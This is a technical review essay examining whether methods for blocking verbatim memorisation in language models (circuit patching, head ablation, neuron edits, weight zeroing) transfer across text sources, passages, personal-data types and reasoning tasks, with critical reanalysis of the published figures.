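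There is some evidence that a recitation draws on memory at many separate points. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compares the probability of each token under two models, one of which had less exposure to the text. If both models expect "is" after "Alice's phone number", that word isn't evidence of memorisation, but a gap between the models on the digits can be. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of positions where the more exposed model had the largest advantage accounted for between 30% and 89% of its total advantage. In the only combination for which the paper describes how these positions cluster, 61% of the stretches with any advantage were a single token long. This pattern doesn't look like one decision at the start followed by a long stretch of playback, although an isolated peak can also reflect legitimate learning rather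 than memorisation.

If recall works this way, the first memorised token is not necessarily the best place to block it. Hakimi and colleagues' method changes the weights of individual neurons in the MLP blocks. One version always edits at the first suitable token of the continuation. The main version scores every suitable position by the suppression expected for a given size of change, picks the best, and then rescores the rest. With at most five neuron edits per passage, the main version left 24.45% of the 634 passages recoverable in at least one of 21 attempts with greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. The closest earlier method left 32.02% recoverable and needed about 75 times as many edits. Hakimi and colleagues describe this as suppressing a continuation from a given prompt, and don't claim to have removed the text.

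Some interventions seem to take effect only once recitation is well under way. *ParaPO* (2025) trains models to prefer paraphrases to verbatim text. In creative writing by Tulu3-8B-SFT, the share of 11-word sequences that overlapped with existing text fell from 16.8% to 12.3%, but the share of 5-word sequences hardly changed. The paper suggests that the model learns to stop reciting after it has produced a long stretch of memorised text, so a user would still get the opening words.

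### From Wikipedia to code, email and web pages

Lasy and colleagues tested transfer to GitHub, Enron emails and Common Crawl (general web pages) only on Branch Comparison pairs, citing limited computing resources. They used the 14-edge Branch Comparison circuit and the 141-edge Memorisation Decision circuit. The table shows the blocking results as percentages of prompts, with Wikipedia included for comparison.

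| Text | Circuit | Memorised token first, no patch | Memorised token first, patched | Alternative token first, patched | Alternative token first, all edges corrupted | Neither first, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 141 edges | 97.35 | 12.93 | 61.37 | 94.50 | 26–39 |
| Wikipedia | 332 edges | 97.35 | 12.93 | 77.71 | 94.50 | 9–22 |
| GitHub | 14 edges | 77.57 | 10.17 | 35.96 | 85.49 | 54–64 |
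| GitHub | 141 edges | 77.57 | 9.25 | 58.02 | 85.49 | 33–42 |
| Emails | 14 edges | 86.41 | 20.47 | 60.42 | 79.63 | 19–40 |
| Emails | 141 edges | 86.41 | 3.28 | 57.29 | 79.63 | 39–43 |
| Common Crawl | 14 edges | 90.54 | 4.46 | 17.98 | 82.32 | 78–82 |
| Common Crawl | 141 edges | 90.54 | 5.24 | 44.64 | 82.32 | 50–55 |

The block transfers very well when measured by the memorised token alone. Both circuits reduced that token's score to about the level of the fully corrupted run on GitHub and Common Crawl. On emails, the 14-edge circuit came within a point of that level, and the 141-edge circuit went far below it.

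With the 14-edge circuit patched on Common Crawl, the model's top prediction was usually neither the memorised token nor the alternative. The memorised token ranked first on 4.46% of prompts and the alternative on 17.98%, so some other token ranked first on at least 77.56%. That share could be as high as 82.02% if the two tokens are identical wherever the memorised one ranks first. In the fully corrupted run, the same calculation gives between 12% and 18%. If the patch simply moved the model from the memorised branch to the other one, the alternative token would be expected to rank first about as often in both runs.

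For the same circuit on GitHub, the two tokens account for at most 46.13% of predictions (10.17% + 35.96%), so at least 53.87% are neither token. The 141-edge circuit restores the alternative token more often on GitHub and Common Crawl, but a large share of its predictions are also neither token.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that blocking may work by promoting other tokens in general rather than by targeting memorisation. The Common Crawl result fits this, but they don't report what the other tokens were, and some may have been plausible words. When only a few edges are patched, some components receive the signal from one last word while others keep the signal from a different one, and the model may then produce a compromise between the two or nonsense.

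The 141-edge circuit's 3.28% on emails is better described as a sign of damage than as an improvement on the target of 19.55%, which is how the paper describes it. On the clean emails, the memorised token ranks first on 86.41% of prompts and the alternative token on 20.66%. These add up to 107.07%, so the two tokens must be the same in at least 7% of pairs. A model that had only switched to the alternative continuation would still produce the shared token on most of those pairs. At 3.28%, the patched model missed it on at least half of them.

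The contrast with inducing memorisation depends on a change of measure. For blocking, Lasy and colleagues emphasise how far the unwanted token falls. For inducing, their main example is how far the wanted token rises: on Common Crawl, the 14-edge circuit raised the memorised token only from 5.24% to 23.81%. But the unwanted token fell just as completely in the inducing tests. On GitHub, for instance, denoising 14 edges cut the alternative token from 85.49% to 12.81%. (The appendix prose quotes that 12.81% as a modest *gain* in memorisation. The memorised token's actual figure was 31.49%.)

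Using the same measure for blocking and inducing makes the comparison fairer. The next table shows how far each patch moved the wanted token from its unpatched level towards its level when every edge is switched. The wanted token is the alternative token in blocking and the memorised token in inducing.

| Text | Circuit | Blocking | Inducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 141 edges | 60% | 66% |
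| GitHub | 14 edges | 34% | 32% |
| GitHub | 141 edges | 63% | 59% |
| Emails | 14 edges | 67% | 5% |
| Emails | 141 edges | 62% | 48% |
| Common Crawl | 14 edges | 17% | 22% |
| Common Crawl | 141 edges | 51% | 49% |

By this measure, only the 14-edge circuit on emails shows a very large gap. The published claim holds in a weaker form, as a difference of degree in the 141-edge circuit. With that circuit, inducing worked slightly better than blocking on Wikipedia but slightly worse on the other three sources, so it lost more of its effect than blocking did when applied to text from outside Wikipedia.

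All of these tests used one model with 125 million parameters and text from one training collection. Lasy and colleagues acknowledged both limits when they presented the tests at a workshop in Vienna in August 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on another model since.

The closest extension is by Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They disabled attention heads one at a time in 18 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They then measured how much the recited text changed, and compared the most important 20% of heads for different kinds of text. (As printed, their importance formula counts the tokens that stay the same, which would rank the heads backwards. Their description of the method suggests that this is a slip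 in the formula.)

In most of the models, the overlap between the lists of important heads for two kinds of text averaged between 14% and 29%, counting heads on both lists as a share of heads on either. Two random choices of 20% of the heads would overlap by 11%. An overlap of 20% means that a third of the heads on one list are also on the other. In the Pythia family, the overlap fell from 46% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 15% in the largest, with 12 billion. Blocking the important heads for one kind of text would therefore miss most of the important heads for another, at least in larger models, and good transfer in a very small model may be a poor guide to larger ones.

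Chen and colleagues also found a few heads that matter for nearly every kind of text, and suggest that these serve memorisation itself. In OLMo3-32B, they made up about 1.4% of all heads. Blocking these heads might work on more kinds of text. But Chen and colleagues measured importance only on memorised text, so the heads could be equally important for all the other text the model generates. In the largest Pythia model and two of the three StarCoder models, no head was in the top 20% for every kind of text.

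Transfer between kinds of text is easier to show for predicting memorisation than for blocking it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on one kind of text to predict which examples Pythia-1.4B would memorise, then tested it on others. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a memorised example above a non-memorised one) averaged 0.961 on the other kinds, against 0.977 on the kind it was trained on. Scores were lower for chat transcripts, at 0.765 to 0.849. Memorised code, mathematics and web pages evidently have features in common, but the model could still use different components to recite each of them.

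### Zero and mean ablation

Lasy and colleagues also tested whether their circuits worked without a matched second text. They replaced the values along the circuit's edges with zero, or with averages over all the clean texts or all the corrupted texts.

| Circuit and measure | No patch | Paired patching | Zero | Mean over clean texts | Mean over corrupted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation Decision, noising: logit gap | −1.36 | 4.1 | 1.04 | 2.36 | 2.22 |
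| Memorisation Decision, denoising: preferred token's logit | 9.4 | 7.6 | 10.70 | −1.05 | −1.22 |
| Branch Comparison, noising: memorised token first | 97.35% | 11.25% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Branch Comparison, denoising: alternative token first | 94.5% | 8.5% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Zero-ablating the Branch Comparison circuit stops the memorised token from ever ranking first, but it seems to do so by breaking the model. In at least 10% of the Wikipedia pairs, the intact model also predicts the memorised token on the other branch, and the ablated model doesn't produce it there either. Lasy and colleagues likewise attribute the result to abnormal values.

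For the Memorisation Decision circuit, the mean ablations moved the logit gap about two thirds of the way to the target (faithfulness scores of 0.65 and 0.63), while zero ablation scored 0.42. Averages from clean and corrupted texts worked almost equally well. If the corrupted texts carried a specific signal to recite, averaging over them should have worked better. Instead, the edges seem to carry information that supports the model's preferred token in each particular text, and the gap rises when almost anything else replaces that information.

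Paired patching therefore damages the model least. With the ablations a developer could use, a falling memorisation count can be very misleading, because it may reflect general damage to the model. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removing 729 randomly chosen heads from GPT-2-XL cut the number of recited passages from 5,540 to 330, but raised perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from 10 to 147. Removing 729 heads that the researchers had identified as redundant left 473 recited passages and slightly lowered perplexity.

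### A fragile trigger and a distributed store

Lasy and colleagues found circuits that were easy to disrupt, but they read *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) as showing that memorised passages resist change even when researchers target the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Both groups studied GPT-Neo-125m. To explain the apparent contradiction, Lasy and colleagues proposed that they had found a compact trigger and that Stoehr and colleagues had found a widely spread store.

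The contradiction is smaller than that account suggests, because Stoehr and colleagues made the model unlearn memorised paragraphs by training only that 0.1% of weights for ten steps. This removed more of the memorised text than training all the weights did, and changed the model's other continuations less. Training a random 0.1% did not achieve this.

Their finding that memorised text is harder to corrupt comes from another experiment, in which they replaced one token of the prompt at a time with a random one. On average, this changed the continuation less for memorised paragraphs than for others. A model can tolerate a changed token in its prompt and still fail when someone alters an edge inside it, so the two groups' results can both be right even if the model has no separate trigger and store.

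There is reasonable evidence that memorisation is spread across the model. Stoehr and colleagues singled out one attention head, but they also found that gradients for memorised text involve many layers and components. The claim that memorisation is hard to change seems weaker, since intervening on 0.1% of the weights worked. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* also reports stopping recitation in Pythia models by intervening on a small set of parameters, mostly in the lower layers. It may be harder to change memorisation without affecting other text, which Stoehr and colleagues repeatedly struggled to do.

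The evidence for a fragile trigger is mixed. Stoehr and colleagues found that recitation of some paragraphs depended heavily on a single distinctive word. When they replaced "email" about 20 tokens before the end of one prompt, the model could recite only 5 of the 50 tokens it had recited before. Chen and colleagues added random noise to models' internal states near the input. Later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less well for memorised sequences, which suggests that recitation does depend on something delicate. The researchers propose their own two-stage account, in which early layers prepare the memorised content and later layers turn it into output. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), summarising earlier work, instead describes a memorised paragraph as depending on many triggers entangled with the model's general abilities. On that view, a safeguard could not target just a small set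 of edges.

Lasy and colleagues' own transfer result is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a trigger. A model should need a trigger to enter a passage, and need it much less once inside, but noising the Memorisation Decision circuit stopped models that were already one token in. One token in may be too early to tell. Noising the same edges 10, 20 and 30 tokens into the passage would show whether the circuit is a trigger, whose effect should fade with distance, or machinery that the model uses for every token, whose effect should not.

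Another test would be to noise the edges at a single token and then let the model write freely. If it wrote one wrong word and then returned to the passage, disrupting the trigger would be a weak safeguard. A control using Branch Comparison pairs built from non-memorised text would also help. If noising the 141 edges displaced the expected next word just as often in these pairs, the edges would have no special role in retrieving memorised text.

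## Whether different memorised passages depend on the same components

If unrelated passages depend on the same few components, a developer could find those components once and block everything the model has memorised. If each passage has its own components, the developer would need a separate block for every passage, including passages nobody knows the model can recite.

Stopping a model from reciting many memorised passages with one intervention doesn't settle whether those passages depend on the same components. The intervention may disable separate components for each passage, or it may weaken the model slightly everywhere, which is often enough to break an exact recitation. How to interpret the result depends largely on how the researchers chose what to disable, and on whether they tested the intervention on passages they hadn't used to make that choice.

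### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr and colleagues found an early candidate for a shared component, an attention head in GPT-Neo-125m. They collected 442 paragraphs that the model could recite for 50 tokens. For 50 of these, they calculated which weights would have to change most to make the model forget the paragraph without altering its other continuations. The weights that stood out were in the matrix that determines what information head 2 in layer 1 copies.

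This head attends mainly to rare words. In one newsletter sign-up text, it attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" and largely ignored the punctuation. Across all the paragraphs, the correlation between a token's frequency and the attention it received from the head was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest of it. One head could then help recall many unrelated paragraphs, each with its own signature.

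However, they never disabled this head to check whether recitation stopped. The 0.1% of weights they retrained to make the model forget paragraphs could lie in any layer. Their patching experiments also pointed to other components. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* later described the work as stopping memorisation by fine-tuning a single head, which is a stronger result than they reported.

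### Neurons located for one passage at a time

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) located a small set of MLP neurons for each memorised passage and switched that set off. They then checked whether the model had lost that passage and kept the others it had memorised.

They also built a test in which they knew which weights held the memorised text. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of the model to memorise it by changing only a small, randomly chosen set of weights, then checked whether each method could find those weights. The five methods ranked in the same order on both tests.

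With the best method, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average. But erasing one passage without also harming others was difficult with all five methods. Even the neurons that matter most to one passage are therefore partly shared with other passages.

This overlap is a problem for deleting a single passage but mildly encouraging for blocking all recitation, because disabling parts found with one passage has some effect on the rest. However, the effect on the target passage was incomplete, and the model may use the shared neurons for all sorts of text.

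### Zeroing a few thousand weights

The most precise intervention on many passages at once is in *Don't Forget!*. The researchers ranked each weight by how much it had helped a Pythia model learn the passages during training. In one training update, the contribution of weight $j$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_j = -\Phi_j\,u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the amount that training on the passage subtracts from the weight. $\Phi_j$ is the slope of the model's loss on that passage (how badly the model predicts it) with respect to the weight, averaged over the course of the update. If the slope is 2 and the update subtracts 0.001, the score is −0.002, so the change to this weight lowered the loss by 0.002. The weights with the most negative scores did the most to store the passage.

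The researchers simulated one such update at each saved checkpoint of the model, with the passage inserted into the training data. They added up each weight's scores over the checkpoints and over 64 memorised passages. Half of these passages occurred more than five times in the training data, and the rest five times or fewer. They were mostly ordinary English, because the researchers had filtered out code and passages with repeated stretches.

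The token embeddings scored highest. Zeroing them stopped recitation but also broke the model's predictions on other text, so the researchers excluded them and ranked only the internal weights.

In Pythia-1B, zeroing the top 0.02% of internal weights stopped nearly all the recitation, even when the ranking used only the first 2,000 training steps. With rankings from later in training, 0.002% was enough, which is fewer than about 20,000 of the model's billion weights. For the smaller interventions, the loss on passages the model had not memorised rose by less than 0.1, an increase of at most about 10% in perplexity. Zeroing a similar number of weights was also effective in the other models the researchers tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

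The researchers chose the weights using the same 64 passages on which they tested the result, and they report no test on other passages. The 20,000 weights amount to about 300 per passage, so the ranking could have picked out a separate small group for each one. Zeroing all these groups together would give the same result as zeroing a shared mechanism. The researchers also zeroed random sets of the same size, but this comparison can't distinguish the two explanations, because zeroing random weights would have little effect in either case.

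Ranking the weights on 32 of the passages and testing on the other 32 would show whether different passages depend on the same weights. If the model also stopped reciting the other 32, the weights would be shared. If it kept reciting them, the method could still suppress known passages but would not protect against unknown ones.

### A single head in the smaller Pythia models

The same researchers have better evidence for a shared mechanism. They compared the weight updates that different passages caused during training and found that frequently duplicated passages tended to change the weights in the same direction, so learning one helped the model learn others. Until about step 20,000, most of this agreement came from attention heads in the lower layers.

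They then zeroed heads one at a time in the three attention layers where the agreement was greatest. Zeroing head 0 in layer 0, the first layer, left only 6 of the 64 passages extractable. (Some of the other 58 may not have been extractable to begin with. The researchers took their passages from a published list, and about 10–20% of those they sampled failed the test on their own hardware.)

They also chose this head using the same 64 passages, but picking one head from a few dozen is far less likely to fit those passages by chance than picking 20,000 weights from a billion. So the result would probably hold for other passages of this kind.

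It is less clear that the head is specific to memorisation. Zeroing it raised the loss on non-memorised passages by about 0.25, or roughly 28% in perplexity. All later layers can use the first layer's output, so the head may do something basic that the model needs for exact recitation but can partly do without when predicting ordinary text. The researchers compare it with simple mechanisms for processing context, such as copying, that other work has found early in training.

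*Don't Forget!* found a single head on which nearly all recitation depended in the models it tested up to 1 billion parameters, but no such head in those from 1.4 billion upwards. Chen and colleagues provide some independent support for a change at about this size. In the Pythia family, most of the fall they found in overlap between kinds of text came between 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and the overlap was down to 17% at 2.8 billion. The search in *Don't Forget!* covered only a few layers of each model, so it could have missed a head elsewhere in the larger models. Still, a component on which nearly all recitation depends seems more likely in small models.

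### Passages of the same kind

Chen and colleagues also compared passages within a single kind of text, again by measuring how much the most important 20% of heads overlapped between passages.

| Model | Two passages of the same kind | Two different kinds of text | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 58% | 46% | 11% |
| Pythia-12B | 68% | 15% | 11% |
| OLMo2-1B | 58% | 52% | 11% |
| OLMo2-32B | 91% | 21% | 11% |
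| StarCoder-7B | 97% | 14% | 11% |

In the largest models, memorised passages of the same kind depend on almost identical attention heads, while the heads used for different kinds overlap little more than expected by chance. An intervention developed on some passages should therefore work on others of the same kind, but a developer might need a separate intervention for each kind.

The highest figures may partly be an artefact of how tied heads are ranked. In a large model, removing one head out of a thousand will often leave a recited passage unchanged. If hundreds of heads tie because removing them has no effect, any fixed rule for ordering them will put many of the same heads in the top 20% for every passage. Ties would also become more common as models grow, which would fit the pattern in the table. Counting only heads whose removal changes at least one token would avoid the problem.

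### Removing heads without using memorised text

A stricter way to look for an intervention that blocks memorisation in general is to choose the components without using any memorised passages. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* does this by looking for heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary text.

The researchers gave every head a gate that either lets its output through or replaces it with zero. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the gates, for 1,000 steps, to minimise

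$$\max(0,\ L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{orig}} - \log r) + \lambda\sum_{h}\sigma(\alpha_h)$$

The first term penalises any rise in the model's loss above its original level $L_{\text{orig}}$, because the researchers set $r$ to 1, which makes $\log r$ zero. The second term adds a small penalty for each head. Its size depends on $\sigma(\alpha_h)$, a number between 0 and 1, and the head's gate closes when that number falls to 0.5 or below. Training therefore tends to close a gate if the model can work without that head.

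They did this once with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The table shows how many sequences each model still reproduced for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Before the removal, GPT-2-XL reproduced 5,540 and each Pythia model reproduced 20,000.

| Model | Text used to choose heads | Heads removed | Still recited | Still recited after random removal |
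|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 473 | 330 |
| GPT-2-XL | LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

The last column is an average over five random choices of the same number of heads. (For GPT-2-XL, the published random counts are identical for 729 and 558 removed heads at all three prompt lengths. This is probably a copying error, so at least one of the two rows is unreliable.)

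The researchers chose the heads without looking at the memorised sequences, so the fall in memorisation can't come from fitting the block to those sequences. One intervention can evidently stop a model from reproducing thousands of unrelated passages.

The sets of heads chosen on WikiText and LAMBADA differed, but removing either set reduced recitation. If recitation depended on a few particular heads, both sets would have to include them. The researchers conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads.

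That argument has a gap, because the paper doesn't report how many heads the sets share. In GPT-2-XL, the sets have 729 and 558 heads, which together is 87 more than the model has, so they must share at least 87. The shared heads could include a few critical ones. In the Pythia models, the sets are small enough to have no heads in common, but they may also share many.

The random removals suggest that recitation in Pythia-2.8B doesn't all depend on one head. Removing 249 of the model's 1,024 heads at random has a 24% chance of including any particular head, so if all recitation depended on one head, random removal should cut it by about 24% on average. It cut recitation by 63%. Some of that was general damage, since the model's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 75% to 36%. But removing the same number of heads, chosen using LAMBADA, cut recitation by 65% and left accuracy at 75%, so general damage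 can't be the whole explanation.

In the Pythia models, the number of heads removed predicts the fall in recitation much better than which heads are removed. The choice of heads mainly affects whether the model still works. This would be expected if many heads each add a little to the model's confidence in the memorised token. Removing the 396 heads chosen on WikiText more than halved the average lead of Pythia-2.8B's top token on memorised text, but only reduced it from 2.0 to 1.9 logits on other text.

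The researchers also counted how often a head puts at least 95% of its attention on a single token. In Pythia-2.8B this happened 1.4 times as often on memorised text as on other text, and the heads that did it tended to focus on the same token. Removing heads reduced the ratio to 1.2. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and it would be more convincing if they had compared memorised text with other text that is equally predictable.

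The counts also exaggerate how much of each passage disappears, because small errors accumulate. If errors are independent, an error rate of about 6% per token is enough to reduce the count from 20,000 sequences to 2,875. Most of a passage could survive with a few wrong words.

### Names, places and nationalities

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) looked for edges involved in leaking different types of personal information. They fine-tuned six small models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, then found a circuit for names, one for locations and one for "race", a label that in their data also covers nationalities and religious groups.

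For each type, they built 1,000 text pairs that differ in one item, such as an arrest in Berlin and the same arrest in New York. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, the attribution method that Lasy and colleagues used, and kept those above the 95th or 99th percentile. They then took the edges that appeared on all three lists and replaced their values with zero or an average.

To measure leakage, the researchers had each model generate 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and counted how many of the names, places and nationalities in the training data appeared. They excluded any that the model had already produced before fine-tuning. The share that leaked fell from about 11% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Large and from 8.5% to 1.2% in GPT-2 Medium, where perplexity rose from about 9 to 10.

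The paper's figures for the size of the effect are inconsistent. The abstract puts the reduction at up to 65%, but the results section puts it at 80–86% across models. The appendix gives GPT-2 Medium's starting level as 7.0%, not 8.5%. The results section also says that precision (the share of leaked items that come from the training data) fell from 60% to "0.5" for Llama-3.2-1B. That is a 99% reduction if "0.5" means 0.5%, or 17% if it means 50%, and both are outside the paper's stated range of 40–90%. Leakage clearly fell a lot, but the exact amount is uncertain.

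The method does seem to affect items that Hughes and colleagues did not use to find the edges. Their prompts covered about 3,000 items, and the data contains about 75,700 tagged ones, so the prompts account for roughly 4%. In GPT-2 Large, the share that leaked fell by about 9 percentage points. Even if every item in the prompts had leaked before the intervention and none leaked after it, they would explain less than half of the drop. (This assumes that the 75,700 are distinct items and not repeated mentions.)

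It is unclear whether the shared edges have anything to do with memorisation. The text pairs compare one name with another in the same sentence, and Hughes and colleagues did not select sentences that the model had memorised. An edge would score highly if it carried any name towards the output, even one that the model had just read in the prompt. Keeping only the edges common to all three types makes the shared edges more likely to be of this kind, because it favours the edges that the model uses most generally. Hughes and colleagues tested different thresholds and types of ablation, but they did not ablate the same number of edges from an unrelated task.

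The three circuits overlap more than the paper's description suggests. Depending on the model and the pair of types, the overlap in edges was between 23% and 50%, which Hughes and colleagues call minimal. But if each list holds the top 5% of all edges, two random lists would overlap by less than 3%. An overlap of 25% means that 40% of the edges on one list are also on the other. (The prose attaches two of the GPT-2 Small figures to the wrong pairs, so the table is the better source.)

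The overlap in attention heads was higher, at 54–96%. Hughes and colleagues infer that different types of personal information share heads but connect them differently. They suggest that this explains why, in earlier work, editing neurons to suppress one type made other types leak more. If so, a developer who tests an intervention only on names could make addresses easier to extract without noticing.

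### Guessed and recalled passages

Whether two passages share components may also depend on how the model reproduces them. If a passage repeats a phrase from the prompt or continues a numbered list, the model can predict most of it without having stored it. *Guess or Recall?* calls a memorised passage guessed if the prompt largely determines at least about half of the continuation, and recalled otherwise.

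To test whether the distinction matches anything inside the model, the researchers recorded which tokens each head attended to while Pythia models processed 64-token passages. They then trained small image classifiers to sort these attention patterns into categories. If the categories reflect real differences in how the model works, the classifiers should learn them easily.

An older scheme divides memorised passages into those that were frequently duplicated, those built from a template, and those the model saw only a few times. When the classifiers sorted text into these three categories plus non-memorised text, they scored 64.7% on the hardest category, which was the passages seen only a few times. When they sorted text into guessed, recalled and non-memorised, they scored 89.0% on the hardest category. Sorting into four categories is harder than sorting into three, but the scores are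 still about 53% and 84% after correcting for chance. The researchers doubt that passages seen only a few times are a separate form of memorisation.

In Pythia-12B, attention in the lower layers, often between matching stretches of text, distinguished guessed passages, while attention in the last few layers to the few tokens just before the current one distinguished recalled passages. The researchers point out that 54% of the samples Stoehr and colleagues used were code, which has a rigid syntax, and suspect that the rare-word head contributes mainly to guessed passages and that blocking it would not stop every form of memorisation.

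*Don't Forget!* seems to contradict this, because it filtered out code and repetition and still found the lower layers most involved. Both findings can be right, because the classifier analysis is designed to discount any attention pattern common to all the categories. A first-layer head that every passage needs would barely register in it, even though disabling that head could stop the model from reproducing any of them. The models also differ in size. The single-head result holds only up to 1 billion parameters, and the classifier analysis used models of 2.8 billion or more.

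The two papers do agree about duplication. Zeroing the first-layer head left only 5 frequently duplicated passages and 1 rare passage extractable. How often a passage appears in the training data affects how well the model retains it through further training, but apparently not which heads the model uses to retrieve it.

Blocking a guessed passage means interfering with the model's ability to continue a pattern in its prompt, which users want it to have. It also achieves little, since another model might produce the same text without having seen it. If most of the passages in a test are guessed, a large fall in recitation may be weak evidence that the block works on the song lyrics and private records that people want to protect. *Guess or Recall?* examines only attention patterns, and suggests disabling attention separately for each form of memorisation as a next step.

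### Differences between model families

The kinds of passages in such a test depend on the model. Chen and colleagues report that strictly structured text, such as code or mathematics, makes up about 75% of the memorised text reproduced by the Pythia models they examined, and 40–45% of that reproduced by the OLMo2 models. The amount reproduced varies by up to a factor of 100 between model families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of the sequences Chen and colleagues sampled.

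The location of the important heads also varies between model families. Chen and colleagues averaged the importance of the heads in each layer and compared these profiles across models. Profiles within the Pythia family had an average similarity of about 0.9, and successive generations of OLMo had similar profiles. Profiles from different families were less alike, and StarCoder's differed most from the rest.

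In both Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B, most of the heads that matter for many kinds of text were in the early and middle layers. In Pythia, their number then declined steadily towards the output, while OLMo2 had another group in the middle and later layers. An intervention designed around Pythia's layers would miss that group.

Much of the evidence on shared components comes from GPT-Neo and Pythia, which were trained on the same dataset. A developer working with another model family could reuse the methods for finding important heads, but would have to run the search again.

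## Memorisation in arithmetic, inference, classification and benchmark questions

A model that has memorised the answer to a sum, the label of a sentence or the solution to an exam question can often work out an answer as well. These tasks therefore allow a stricter test of an intervention that blocks memorisation, because once the memorised answer is removed, the model should give the one it computes.

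These experiments study different kinds of memorisation. In some, researchers plant wrong answers in the training data. In others, the model memorises a true fact or a benchmark question that leaked into training. A network may store a false sum differently from a paragraph, so an intervention that transfers from one kind of planted answer to another might not stop the model from reciting text.

### Planted answers that compete with reasoning

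In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of transfer between types of task. They trained models on two tasks that can be answered either by recalling a memorised answer or by working one out.

In the addition task, the model adds four numbers between 1 and 999. When the third and fourth numbers are one of ten chosen pairs, the training data gives a meaningless code instead of the sum. One such pair is 91 and 497, so for 21 + 285 + 91 + 497, the memorised answer is the code and the computed answer is 894.

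In the inference puzzle, the model reads a list of statements that includes "Rose is eagle", "Rose is crimson" and "Vicky is eagle", and has to name Vicky's colour. By analogy with Rose, the answer is crimson. But if Vicky usually went with red in training, the model may answer "red". (The paper's main text gives each name one fixed colour, while its supplement gives each name five, so it is unclear how specific the memorised association is.)

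The model has learned that a certain pair goes with a certain code, or a certain name with a certain colour, which is closer to knowing a fact about someone than to memorising a passage. The test questions in both tasks are new combinations, so the model isn't recalling a particular training example.

To find the neurons involved, the researchers looked for pairs of nearly identical questions that the model answered in different ways. For addition, they swapped the first two numbers, and for the puzzle they reordered the statements. They recorded the model's internal state after it had read each question. What they call a neuron is a single number in that state at a given layer. They ranked neurons by how strongly their values correlated with the kind of answer, then shifted the highest-ranked ones while the model answered:

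$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\rho_i)\cdot|\text{NMD}_i|$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's value, and $\rho_i$ is its correlation with the kind of answer the researchers want. $\text{NMD}_i$ is the difference between the neuron's average values for the two kinds of answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. Suppose a neuron averages 0.5 before computed answers and 0.2 before memorised ones. With $\alpha = 2$, the researchers would add 0.6 to the neuron's value to push the model towards computing.

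These models' answers were probably easy to change. The researchers stopped training when the model gave a mixture of memorised and computed answers, which for addition was 62% memorised and 38% computed. If swapping two numbers changes a model's answer, the model only slightly favoured that answer to begin with. Recited text can be much harder to change, as the top token's large lead on memorised passages in Pythia-2.8B suggests.

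### Exchanging neurons between the tasks

The researchers then used the neurons from each task on the other, in versions of Llama 3.2 that they had fine-tuned on these tasks.

| Task | Neurons found on | Memorised answers that became computed | Computed answers that became memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Inference | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Inference | Addition | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Addition | Addition | 92.3% | 66.7% |
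| Addition | Inference | 15.4% | 9.3% |

Intervening on the addition neurons blocked memorised answers to the puzzle as well as intervening on the puzzle's own neurons did. Intervening on the inference neurons had little effect on addition, where 69.2% of the memorised answers stayed the same.

The samples seem to have been very small. The percentages for blocking are consistent with counts out of 41 puzzles and 13 sums, so 92.3% is probably 12 of 13 sums and 15.4% is 2 of 13. Even with so few sums, that difference is too large to be due to chance. The tie at 65.9% is less informative, since 27 successes out of 41 are compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 80%.

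Huang, Fu and colleagues suggest that addition is more rigidly structured than the puzzle, so the model separates memorising from generalising more clearly on it, which makes the neurons found there more widely useful. This may be right, but neurons that worked as a general switch should work in both directions, and the suggestion doesn't explain why the addition neurons were less than half as good as the puzzle's own neurons at pushing answers *towards* memorisation.

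The shifts may also have failed on addition because they were too small. Their sizes came from the inference puzzle, and the paper doesn't show whether larger ones would have worked. General fragility is a less likely cause, because when the researchers fine-tuned Llama again with a different random seed, intervening on the original neurons still converted 62.5% of memorised answers on the puzzle and 77.1% on addition.

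Another possibility is that the addition neurons simply disturb recall, and the model then falls back on the computed answer. The random control doesn't rule this out. In it, the researchers shifted the same number of randomly chosen neurons, each by a random amount of up to $v$ in either direction, where $v$ was the largest shift in the real intervention. Every answer was then neither the memorised one nor the computed one.

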